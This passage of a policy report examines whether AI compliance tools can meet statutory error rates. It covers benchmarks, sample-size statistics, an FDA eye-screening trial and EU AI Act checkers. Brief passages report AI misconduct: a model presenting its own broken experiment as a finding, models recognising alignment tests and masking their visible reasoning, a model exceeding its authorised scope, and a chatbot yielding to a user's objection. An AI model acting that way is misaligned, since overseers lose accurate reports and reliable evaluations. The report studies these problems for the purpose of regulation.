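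A follow-up exercise came closer to what a regulator would want to know. Other experts judged how bad the failures were on tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5 had lost. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and about 3% were "catastrophic", meaning that the work would have been harmful or dangerously wrong in real use. GPT-5 lost about six comparisons in ten, so close to 2% of everything it produced would have been catastrophic. GPT-5 is a 2025 model, and newer ones probably do better. But the sample trigger clause allows a tool to be wrong in no more than 1% of cases of any kind, and a win rate doesn't show whether a model meets that limit.

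### GDPval scores in 2026

Scores rose quickly after the launch. By December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% against professionals on the same 220 tasks (Arora, 2025, *GDPVAL*).

The scores published most regularly in 2026 compare AI models with each other and involve no human work. They come from GDPval-AA, a version of the benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. An AI model acts as judge, and at the start of the year it was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Artificial Analysis converts the results to Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side beats the other.

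In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, the leaders in late November 2026 were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 1866, Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each rating has a margin of about 26 points, so the order of the three means little. Artificial Analysis sets the scale by fixing another AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. By the usual Elo formula, Claude Opus 5.5 would beat that model in about 82% of comparisons. No point on the scale represents a human professional. Artificial Analysis gives each model one overall rating and no ratings by occupation, so the benchmark has no 2026 score for compliance officers.

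Future benchmarks may cover compliance work even less. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing its fields by their share of the economy. Their own benchmark, from November 2026, concentrates on fields where the most advanced models are worth their price, such as chip design and quantitative trading. It includes law and finance but leaves out government, the sector where GDPval puts compliance officers. This choice is reasonable for tracking the frontier of AI, but a legislature interested in routine filings may have to commission its own test.

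### Whole projects and staff work

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *Remote Labor Index*. They collected 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, each with the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's product. The projects had taken 28.9 hours on average, about four times as long as a GDPval task, and ranged from game development and architecture to data analysis. An AI agent receives the brief and the files, and trained evaluators decide whether its product satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's did and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best agent reached 2.5%.

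At about the same time, the best models matched professionals on nearly half of GDPval's tasks and on one freelance project in forty. Part of the gap probably comes from the subject matter, since much of the index is design and media work, which has little in common with a risk summary. The length of the projects also accounts for part of it. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. Compliance duties vary in length too. Writing up one incident may take an afternoon, while a yearly audit takes weeks, so a model's score on the first is a poor guide to its performance on the second. The 2.5% figure is too old to describe the models of late 2026.

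Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval. The higher rate doesn't by itself show that their grading is more reliable, because evaluators agree easily when nearly every product fails. Two people who rejected everything would agree every time. Agreement is informative only when models do well enough to produce close cases, which an official certifying a tool will have to judge.

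Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its staff's work in October 2026. Six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the results against the standards they apply to employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. Epoch would still have rejected every piece or sent it back for revision.

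In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. A firm that automated its safety testing could make the same mistake and send a regulator a broken test as evidence of what its model can't do.

In November Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top its index of general capability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard. Hong and her co-authors did drop one task, making basic charts, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets a chart right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

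How a benchmark combines its grades also matters, because a model can average 65% without producing a single acceptable piece of work. GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long professional documents, also counts the attempts that meet every criterion. GPT-6 Astra led that test by meeting every criterion on 31% of attempts (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026). All-or-nothing scoring suits legal duties better than an average does, since a report that omits one required item is incomplete.

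### Tests built for AI regulation

Unlike these benchmarks, *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can judge compliance with a particular law, the EU AI Act. Almost no developer publishes its technical documentation, so the researchers generated some. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini invent high-risk AI systems for eight uses, such as credit scoring and exam proctoring. For each use and each of five articles of the Act, GPT-4.1 mini wrote excerpts of the documentation that a developer might give an assessor. The researchers steered a third of the 120 excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a violation.

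Six people with legal training, some of them still students, set the reference scores. Three of them rated each excerpt from 1 to 5 on how likely it was to comply with the article in question, and the median was taken as the correct answer. Ten language models then rated the same excerpts, and the table shows five of them. The second column shows how closely each model agreed with the experts, with 1 being perfect agreement. The third shows the average number of points by which the model scored above or below the experts, so a positive number means the model was more lenient than they were.

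| Model | Agreement with the experts | Average difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.86 | −0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | −0.07 |
| Grok 4 | 0.83 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | +0.46 |
| o3 mini | 0.62 | +0.74 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored within one point of the experts on 113 of the 120 excerpts. OpenAI's o3 mini gave higher scores than the experts on 54.2% of the excerpts and lower scores on only 1.7%. Leniency is more dangerous than harshness in a compliance checker, because a lenient checker clears systems that break the law. When Marino and colleagues told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient but agreed less well with the experts on every other measure.

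These are good results for models that received no special training, and newer models would probably score higher. But the reference standard is a problem, because the experts' agreement with one another was 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which Marino and colleagues call too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from one annotator who was consistently severe and another who was consistently generous. On one excerpt about credit scoring, the three experts gave scores of 1, 5 and 5. The benchmark uses the median, 5, so it treats the excerpt as very likely to comply, although one expert thought it very unlikely.

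A five-point scale does not directly give an error rate, because a regulator would first have to decide which scores count as a pass. A model that scores only one point away from the experts can fall on the other side of that line. Gemini was more than one point away on seven excerpts, which alone make up nearly 6% of the set. The excerpts are also fictional, and Marino and colleagues present the benchmark as a starting point, not as proof that models are ready for legal practice. These results do not show how well the EU AI Act checkers already available to firms perform.

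Marino and Lane propose a more demanding test as part of their programme for "computational compliance". They imagine two programs that run throughout an AI system's life. The Inspector checks the system for breaches of the law, and the Mechanic repairs any that the Inspector finds, for example by filtering a dataset or retraining a model. The two repeat this cycle until the Inspector finds none.

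The proposed benchmark would consist of snapshots of complete AI systems, including their training data, model weights, code, documentation and logs. Human experts would mark what is wrong with each one. Researchers could then measure an Inspector's accuracy and speed, how often a Mechanic's repairs succeed, and how often the two get stuck in an endless loop. This would test far more of a compliance duty than AIReg-Bench does, because a document can describe a safeguard that the code lacks. The benchmark is still only a design, with no snapshots or results.

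The design is partly circular. Researchers would need an Inspector they already know to be sound to test a Mechanic, and a sound Mechanic to test whether an Inspector's diagnoses are usable. Experts could fill in for either at first, at some expense. Marino and Lane also warn that real grey areas in compliance would put the whole project at risk, and the disagreements in AIReg-Bench suggest that such areas exist.

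A drafter who borrowed from both Marino and Lane and the sample trigger clause by O'Keefe and Frazier would also have to reconcile their definitions of "false positive". Marino and Lane use the term for a non-compliant system that the Inspector passes, while O'Keefe and Frazier use it for a harmless model that the tool flags. A statute that mixed the two definitions could set its strictest limit on the less harmful mistake.

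### What can inflate a score

A model that has seen the test questions during training can score well without being able to do the work. Zhang, Da and colleagues tested for this by writing new problems to match a popular public set (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). Several families of models did worse on the new problems, although the strongest models showed little difference.

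GDPval is open to the same problem, since the 220 tasks behind its scores are public. Training aimed at a benchmark can also raise a model's score, even if the training data doesn't include the test. OpenAI trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether its GDPval performance would improve, and it did. The score alone can't show whether such a model is better at the work or only at the test. Mazeika and colleagues guard against leaks by keeping 230 of their 240 projects private. A regulator could do the same, although firms would find it harder to challenge a finding based on a secret test.

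Benchmark scores can also overstate a model's ability because the inputs are tidy. A GDPval request contains everything the model needs to know, and the model answers once. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or conversations with colleagues. Much compliance work depends on those things. When the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length, removing hints about where to find data and how to approach the job, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

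Graders also reward good presentation. In the first round of GDPval, GPT-5 did best on accuracy, but Claude Opus 4.1, which did best on formatting and layout, won overall. Patwardhan and colleagues then gave GPT-5 a long prompt, much of it telling the model to check how its files looked, and let it choose the best of four attempts. The black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDF files disappeared, and the prompt raised its win rate by five percentage points. A client may well care about appearance, but a regulator should care much more about whether the figures are right.

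AI judges have biases too. The automated grader that OpenAI built for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, and did worse on the output of strong OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models tend to favour their own answers. Some newer benchmarks grade analysis and presentation separately, including AA-Briefcase, which tests long office projects (Artificial Analysis, 2026). GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor on analysis in AA-Briefcase but worse on presentation, and it scored about 45 points lower on GDPval-AA. Artificial Analysis also runs a legal benchmark that gives no credit to a document with a material invented fact, however good the rest is. A benchmark for compliance reports could adopt the same rule.

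The fourth problem is that models may behave differently when they suspect a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether an AI system behaves as its developer intends. The institute also found that recent models are better at controlling what their visible reasoning shows when asked to, so an evaluator can't rely on that reasoning to find out whether a model suspected a test.

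A model's ability to recognise a test probably matters little when a tool summarises a document, since the model has no obvious reason to summarise worse outside a test. It matters a good deal when the compliance task is itself to test a model, as in the hypothetical bill about pathogens, because a model that recognises the test could hide what it can do. It also makes perfect scores hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised scope when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That may be a real improvement, but an official would still want to know how often the newer model realised it was being tested.

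### Single tries, repeated tries and time horizons

Most benchmarks give a model one try at each question, or average over a few. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model is right every time. The Google researchers built its 544 questions, which are easy for people, from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to answer correctly across repeated tries and close variants of the question. Kelly and colleagues describe this as the difference between a model's ceiling, which ordinary benchmarks measure, and its floor.

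The share of failures rises from 2–4% to 14%. The gap may be smaller for compliance documents, because visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers and most filings are text. The questions also came from known failures. Even so, a law needs the worst-case figure, because a firm can word the same facts in many ways and the tool should reach the same verdict each time.

An inconsistent tool is also easy to exploit. Suppose a checker wrongly clears a dangerous model 4% of the time and its mistakes are independent between runs. A developer who ran it ten times would have about a one in three chance of getting at least one pass, and under a safe harbour one pass might be enough. Marino and colleagues similarly worry that developers could rewrite their documentation until a language model approves it.

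Time horizons, a measure from the evaluation group METR, need particular care because they sound so much like a legal threshold. METR's researchers collect software tasks and record how long skilled people take to finish each one. They then give the tasks to a model and fit a curve through the results, on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The length of task at which the curve passes 50% is the model's time horizon. If h is that horizon, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

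1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR reads the curve at one half because the data fix its middle more firmly than its ends.

A model with a 50% time horizon of five hours fails half of the five-hour tasks. In November 2025 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Extending the curve through those two points to 99%, roughly the accuracy required by the sample trigger clause, gives a horizon of about seven seconds. That figure is unreliable because the fitted curve is a poor guide so far from most of the data. Still, a tool could meet a statutory requirement for "an eight-hour time horizon" and fail half of its eight-hour tasks. METR designed time horizons to track progress from one model to the next, and they are useful for that. However, they are based on software tasks and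 don't distinguish a false alarm from a missed violation.

### Naming a benchmark in a statute

Benchmarks quickly become too easy for new models. When the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model scored 98% on that tier. Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis had replaced three older tests in its main index with harder ones.

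Suppose that in September 2025, when the best win rate on GDPval was 47.6%, a legislature had written a 70% win rate into a law's automatability trigger. GPT-5.2 would have reached that threshold in December. The law would then have come into force based on five compliance tasks, with no evidence about the error rate or what the work would cost a small firm.

A rating required by statute might also lose its meaning when the benchmark is revised. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a rating of 1932 on an earlier version of GDPval-AA in June. The top model on the November version has a rating of 1866, but this doesn't mean that models got worse. If a law had required a rating of 1900, whether a model met it would have depended on which version the official consulted.

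Test conditions can matter as much as the edition. In *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, Buntz (2026) reports two results for one model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. Every leading system scored below 1% when the benchmark came out. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, which treats all developers' models alike, and 99.9% with OpenAI software that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between steps. The standard set-up is fairer for comparing models, but a vendor would sell its compliance tool with the supporting software, so the second figure is closer to what a firm would get. A statute would have to specify which set-up counts.

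An official also can't assume that a published benchmark is sound. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart announced that Epoch's latest reviews had verified one benchmark and found three flawed. Four others came with too little information for Epoch to reach a verdict.

A legislature could avoid most of these problems by describing the test it wants instead of naming an existing one. The act could require new, unpublished tasks drawn from the duty itself, with the messy records that firms actually hold. It could also require a pass or fail verdict on each task, with the same verdict on repeated runs. But at GDPval's rate of nine comparisons per task and over an hour per comparison, experts would need about 2,000 hours to grade one tool on 220 tasks, and they would have to repeat the work for each new version.

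## How much testing a legal error rate requires

When a legislature commissions its own test, the number of cases it needs depends on the error rate it wrote into the law. O'Keefe and Frazier's sample clause lets a tool wrongly clear at most 1% of the models the act covers and wrongly flag at most 1% of the others. Checking those limits takes a few hundred models of each kind, and someone must already know which ones the act covers. That is a small test by the standards of aircraft software, but it is far from feasible for AI models that help people make pathogens.

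### The 299-case rule

Suppose a tool misses a share p of the covered models, and testers give it n covered models chosen independently of one another. The chance that it gets every one right is (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, this chance is 37% for 100 models, 13% for 200 and just under 5% for 299. A higher miss rate makes a clean run even less likely, so 299 models without a miss show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 1%. This means that a tool that misses 1% or more would rarely pass the test, not that a tool that passes is 95% likely to be good enough.

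Testing the false positive rate requires another 299 models, all outside the act, because results on harmless models don't measure how often the tool misses dangerous ones. The total is 598 if the tool makes no mistakes.

Testers can allow a few mistakes if they use more cases. The table shows how many covered models a test needs at 95% confidence, and how often the test would pass a tool with a true miss rate of 0.5%.

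| Misses allowed | Covered models needed | Chance that the 0.5% tool passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 12 | 1,941 | 82% |

A tool with half the error rate the act allows would fail the shortest test nearly four times in five. The secretary would need to test it on almost 2,000 covered models to give it a fair chance of passing.

The clause contains neither a confidence level nor a number of cases, so the secretary has to choose them. At 80% confidence, 161 cases without an error would be enough, and at 50% confidence only 69. The error rate observed in a test can also differ from the true rate. A tool that misses one of 100 covered models in a test has an observed rate of 1%, but at 95% confidence its true rate could be as high as 4.7%. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that a claim about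 reliability has to specify both the level required and the strength of the evidence for it, but the sample clause specifies only the level.

### What a clean record is worth

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if an observer starts with no opinion about a piece of software, and it has run without failure for a time T, the chance that it will run for a further time t is T / (T + t). So there is only an even chance that it will last as long again. Similarly, after 299 verdicts without an error, there is about an even chance that the tool will make a mistake somewhere in the next 299 covered models.

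A vendor's track record adds only limited assurance. By similar reasoning, if its last four products all met a standard, there is still a one in six chance that the fifth will not.

Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered a requirement that a system fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testing a single copy would take more than a million years, on average, to show one failure, and testing ten copies at once would take about 114,000 years. A 1% limit is far less demanding, and Littlewood and Strigini accept that testing can establish modest levels of reliability. But a legislature worried about pathogens might well want a stricter limit on misses. Testing would require 2,995 cases without a miss for a 0.1% limit and about 30,000 for a 0.01% limit.

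A regulator could combine several weaker tools to reach a low error rate, but would still have to test how often they fail together. Suppose three tools each miss 10% of dangerous models, and the law treats a model as covered if any of them flags it. If the tools fail independently, all three will miss only one dangerous model in a thousand. Butler and Finelli studied aircraft software for which separate teams write several versions of a program, and concluded that nobody can simply assume independence. Some inputs are hard for every version. Compliance tools might share even more weaknesses, since several vendors could build on the same language model. To measure how often all three tools fail together, testers would need as many cases as they would for a single tool with that error rate.

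The test cases also have to resemble real use. Zhao distinguishes tests that look for faults, which favour hard or suspicious cases, from tests that estimate how often a system will fail in service. A vendor who has fixed a hundred faults may have improved the tool very little. In an old study of large IBM programs, about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Zhao calculates that removing a hundred such faults prevents one failure every fifty years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many.

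### Finding models whose status is known

The clause doesn't specify a reference standard for counting a tool's mistakes. One of the act's criteria is whether a model makes a novice 50% more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen. The direct test is to give some people the model and others only the internet, then compare their results.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus and randomly assigned half of the participants to use the leading chatbots, with the safety filters off, as well as the internet. The others had only the internet.

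Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with chatbots was 0.79 times the rate without, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, and the act's threshold of 1.5 is well within it. A later analysis pooling all five tasks estimated a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. So a careful eight-week trial could not show whether the models of mid-2025 were above or below the threshold. It also couldn't have classified any individual model, because participants could switch between models from three companies.

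The trial was too small because few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without chatbots and 40% with them. If the success rate without chatbots is really 6.6%, a trial would need roughly 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% relative improvement. Establishing the status of 299 covered models this way would take about 650,000 novices, and the uncovered models would need trials too.

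Expert verdicts would be quicker to obtain. But if the experts are wrong 5% of the time, a perfect tool will appear to make about 15 mistakes in 299 cases, and will fail. A tool trained on the same experts' verdicts might copy their mistakes and pass with a perfect score. Written tests may not show how useful a tool is in practice. Models had already outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge before the trial began, yet participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

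A legislature could avoid part of the difficulty by changing the act's definition to cover any model that reaches a certain score in a specified evaluation by a named laboratory. Testers would then have a correct answer for every model, because the laboratory's result would be correct by law. Whether a high score means that a model helps people make pathogens would remain a separate question, but the legislature could settle it once, with expert advice, instead of leaving it to every dispute about a tool.

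Even with a better definition, testers would need covered models to test. Building 299 of them from scratch, at the act's threshold of $10 million in computing each, would cost about $3 billion and add 299 models of the kind the law is meant to control.

### When dangerous models are rare

The rarity of dangerous models also makes the tool less useful once firms start running it. If 5 of 1,000 models are truly covered, a tool that exactly meets both 1% limits will almost certainly flag those 5. It will also flag about 10 of the 995 harmless ones, so about two out of three flags will be wrong.

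That is not a reason to reject the tool, because nobody would need to evaluate the other 985 models by hand. But the firms behind the 15 flagged models would presumably want a manual evaluation before giving up their exports. If each evaluation cost $1 million, as O'Keefe supposed it might, the total would be $15 million, or $15,000 for each of the 1,000 models. That is more than the $10,000 price cap, and the firms with flagged models would pay all of it, even though the tool had flagged most of those models wrongly.

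Overall accuracy is a poor measure when positives are this rare, because a program that cleared every model would be right 99.5% of the time. The sample clause therefore sets separate limits for false positives and false negatives. Replacing them with a requirement of 99% accuracy would let that program pass.

Because covered models are rare, a bad tool is also hard to catch in use. A tool with a 1% miss rate would let through one dangerous model for every 20,000 models screened, and nobody would have a reason to look again at a model the tool had cleared. To gather 299 covered models from such a population, testers would have to examine about 60,000.

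### Twenty vendors and one certificate

The more vendors a trigger attracts, the more likely it is that at least one bad tool passes by luck. A tool with a true miss rate of 1.5%, above the 1% the act allows, will pass the 299-case test about 1% of the time. If 20 vendors each submit such a tool, the chance that at least one passes is about 20%, and a single pass brings the law into force. This calculation assumes that the tools make mistakes independently. If they all run on the same underlying model, their results will tend to be correlated and the chance will be lower.

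The same thing happens if one vendor tries repeatedly with fresh test cases. Reusing the same cases makes the problem worse, because the vendor can learn from its mistakes.

The usual statistical remedy is to make each test stricter. With 20 applicants, requiring an error-free run on 597 covered models from each, instead of 299, would keep to under 5% the chance of certifying at least one tool with an error rate at or above the 1% limit. The secretary would need to know how many tools vendors had tried, including those they tested privately and abandoned. Medical researchers deal with this by registering their trials publicly before they begin, and a statute could require vendors to do the same.

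### Related cases, updates and applicants who adapt

The 299-case rule assumes independent cases. Testers with too few dangerous models would probably make many versions of each by fine-tuning, which means training a model a little further. Thirty base models with ten versions each would make 300 cases. But if the tool always gives the same verdict on all ten versions of a model, the test has only 30 independent cases, and finding no misses would show only that the miss rate is below about 10%. Zhao warns that 2,000 related observations can hold far less information than 2,000 independent ones.

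A certificate also describes only the version of the tool that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. They see no way to gain confidence in the repaired version except to run it for a long time without a failure. Vendors often update AI tools, and a tool that calls another company's language model may change without its vendor doing anything. If a tool changed every month and each version needed 598 fresh cases, testers would need more than 7,000 a year. The models that firms submit will also change, so an old result may not apply to a new kind of network even if the tool has stayed the same.

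An error rate measured on a random sample also doesn't account for applicants who try to cause errors. A developer who wants to export a dangerous model can adjust it until the tool clears it, even if the tool's measured miss rate is only 1%. Zhao treats security against attackers as separate from reliability and as needing its own evidence, but the sample trigger clause doesn't require any.

### A certified machine: screening for diabetic eye disease

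In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. It checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage that can blind people with diabetes. Patients with more than mild disease should see an eye specialist.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial that led to the decision. The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care practices in 2017. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. The researchers agreed with the FDA beforehand that the system should find at least 85% of the people with disease and clear at least 82.5% of those without it. Of the 819 people with usable results, 198 had the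 disease, and the system found 173 of them. It cleared 556 of the other 621. After a statistical adjustment, the rates were 87.2% for finding disease and 90.7% for clearing people without it.

The system therefore missed about one case in eight. It would have failed the sample clause's standard badly, but the FDA still had good reasons to approve it. The FDA explained in its decision, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, that the disease progresses slowly, so a later screening can catch what an earlier one missed. A false alarm leads to an eye examination that the patient should have every year anyway. The alternative was also poor, since fewer than half of people with diabetes kept to the recommended schedule of eye examinations, and ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly had found between 33% and 73% of cases in earlier studies. By contrast, if a test misses a dangerous model and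 the developer exports its weights, a later test can't undo the export.

The 85% target was also less strict than it looks, because the trial formally tested whether the true detection rate was above 75% and used 85% as the rate it expected to see. The confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the data do not rule out a true rate slightly below 85%. Because the gap between 75% and 85% is wide, the plan called for only 149 people with the disease and 682 without. Showing that the true rate was at least 85% would have taken many more patients.

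The sample clause's biggest gap is the lack of a reference standard. For the eye software, one existed years before the product did. Specialist photographers took wider and more detailed images of every patient, and a reading centre in Wisconsin graded them. Three experienced readers, who did not see the AI's result, voted on where each eye belonged on an established severity scale. The centre had long graded eyes for major clinical trials, and its judgement did not depend on the ordinary doctors whose work the software would replace, so the researchers could show that the software did better than many doctors.

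The disease is also common. Nearly a quarter of the analysed patients had it, partly because the researchers recruited people with high blood sugar midway through the trial to get enough cases, then corrected for this in the results. Bhaskaranand, Ramachandra and colleagues (2019) tested another company's system on an even larger sample of 101,710 patient visits in *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System*. Patients also have no reason to fool the camera, and they can't keep altering their retinas until they pass.

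The researchers took precautions that a compliance statute could copy. An outside firm locked the software before the trial and kept its maker from touching it or seeing the results. The researchers also reported the 33 people for whom the system gave no verdict because of poor images, ten of whom had the disease. A compliance tool that declined to judge difficult models could look very accurate on the rest, and the sample clause has no rule for counting such cases. In a separate test, 24 people went through the whole procedure ten times each, and the system gave 23 of them the same verdict every time it could read the images. The leading language models are less consistent, even on questions people find easy.

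The trial also shows how much a laboratory result can overstate a tool's accuracy. An almost identical version had missed 3% of cases in a laboratory set of images, and the share missed in the clinics was about four times as high. The researchers attribute the drop in accuracy partly to novice photographers and partly to the reference standard, which drew on images that the AI was not given.

The FDA turned some of this into general rules for software that diagnoses eye disease, set out in eCFR's *Diagnostic Devices*. Makers must give a confidence interval for every performance measure and test the software under the conditions in which clinics will use it. They may not treat several samples from one patient as independent without good reason. They also need a plan that specifies how large a product change must be before it could affect safety. When the company later moved to a cheaper handheld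 camera that takes one picture per eye instead of two, it ran another trial at eight sites over nine months of 2023 (*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*). *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of another system with more than 1,200 patients in total.

*Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening*, a paper from December 2025, notes that other AI systems had been slow to follow the success of autonomous eye screening. None of the foundation models for eye care, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, had become an FDA-cleared device. IDx-DR answers one question about one kind of photograph, which makes it much easier to certify than a general-purpose agent that handles whatever a compliance department sends it.

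Some compliance tasks, such as checking a transparency report under California's SB 53 for missing items, are similar enough to the eye examination for this kind of test to work. Testers could delete one required item from each of several hundred copies of complete reports and know the right verdict on each without asking an expert. The copies would come from a small number of developers, so testers could not count them all as independent. They would also learn only whether the tool notices missing items. To judge whether a report describes a risk misleadingly, they would still need experts, who may disagree.

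## Evidence from compliance tools in use

Researchers found the gap between the eye software's results in the laboratory and in clinics only because they tried it in clinics. Many firms already pay for compliance software, but most of the evidence from its use consists of vendors' customer counts, agencies' approval counts, and users' estimates of the hours they saved. An official who has to certify that a task can be automated needs to know how often the tool was wrong and how much of the work people still did, and those numbers are rare.

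### Checkers for the EU AI Act

Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, tested tools that firms can already use to find out how the Act applies to their AI systems. They found 45 such tools through Google, GitHub, LinkedIn and the store for custom versions of ChatGPT. They kept 12 that were popular, open to the public, based on the final text of the Act and able to make an assessment. One of the 12 comes from the European Commission, and another, from a non-profit organisation, had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

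Only two of the 12 tools use AI, and one of those mostly follows a script. Eight are questionnaires that use fixed rules to turn a user's answers into a report, and two analyse technical material such as a model's documentation or benchmark results.

The researchers wrote six scenarios to cover the main branches of the Act: emotion recognition in a workplace (prohibited), software that screens CVs (high-risk), a shop's chatbot (subject to transparency duties), a general-purpose model, a spam filter (minimal risk) and a model used only for research (outside the Act). They then filled in each questionnaire for each scenario, which produced 48 reports, all from tools without AI.

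All eight questionnaires produced a risk level and a list of duties. Four did not establish whether the user was a provider, which develops an AI system, or a deployer, which uses one. The Act gives providers and deployers different duties, so a small firm that only uses a CV screener could receive a list of things only the developer can do, and not be told its own duties. Six did not establish whether the user had an AI model or an AI system, which the Act also treats differently.

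The advice was often vague. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely". The share in collections of scientific text is 13% to 23%, although Tao and colleagues warn that scientific prose is not a fair baseline for legal advice. Some hedging is correct, because the law often depends on facts the tool doesn't have. Tao and colleagues object that the reports rarely distinguish missing facts, which the user could supply, from conditions in the law itself.

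They also found that 168 (76%) of the 220 sentences containing words like "must" or "should" were not instructions the user could carry out. If a plain statement of a duty counts as useful, the share of unhelpful sentences falls to 15%.

The tools cover some parts of the Act much better than others:

| Part of the AI Act | Checkers that cover it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 10 |
| Classification as high-risk | 10 |
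| Transparency duties | 9 |
| General duties of providers | 6 |
| Risk management | 5 |
| Data governance | 5 |
| Record-keeping | 4 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 4 |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | 3 |

The tools cover tasks well when a few questions can settle them, but less well when a firm would have to produce evidence, such as its logs or test results. Some of this gap reflects what the makers set out to build, since some tools are only meant to classify a system.

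This gives little support to the sample trigger clause by O'Keefe and Frazier. Both involve classification, but the questionnaires classify a system from its owner's description of it, whereas the clause requires a tool that measures what a model can do. None of the 12 checkers tested whether a user's answers were complete or consistent before reaching a conclusion. In one questionnaire, ticking "real-time biometric identification" led straight to the verdict that the system was prohibited, even though the ban covers police use and not every private use. A user with a lawful system could get past the question only by ticking "none".

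Tao and colleagues conclude that the current tools are useful only for early orientation, and that firms should not treat the tools' reports as evidence of compliance. That seems right for these tools. The researchers give no error rate because they decided that the correct legal answer often depended on facts outside the scenarios. They studied mostly online forms, so their results provide little evidence about what a language model could do with a firm's full records.

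Its evidence about AI consists of two anecdotes about one chatbot. Given the same scenario and prompt, the chatbot wrongly called the system prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o and correctly called it high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, it changed its verdict from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected. The user was right, but a user who merely wanted a milder verdict could also have objected.

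### FedRAMP 20x

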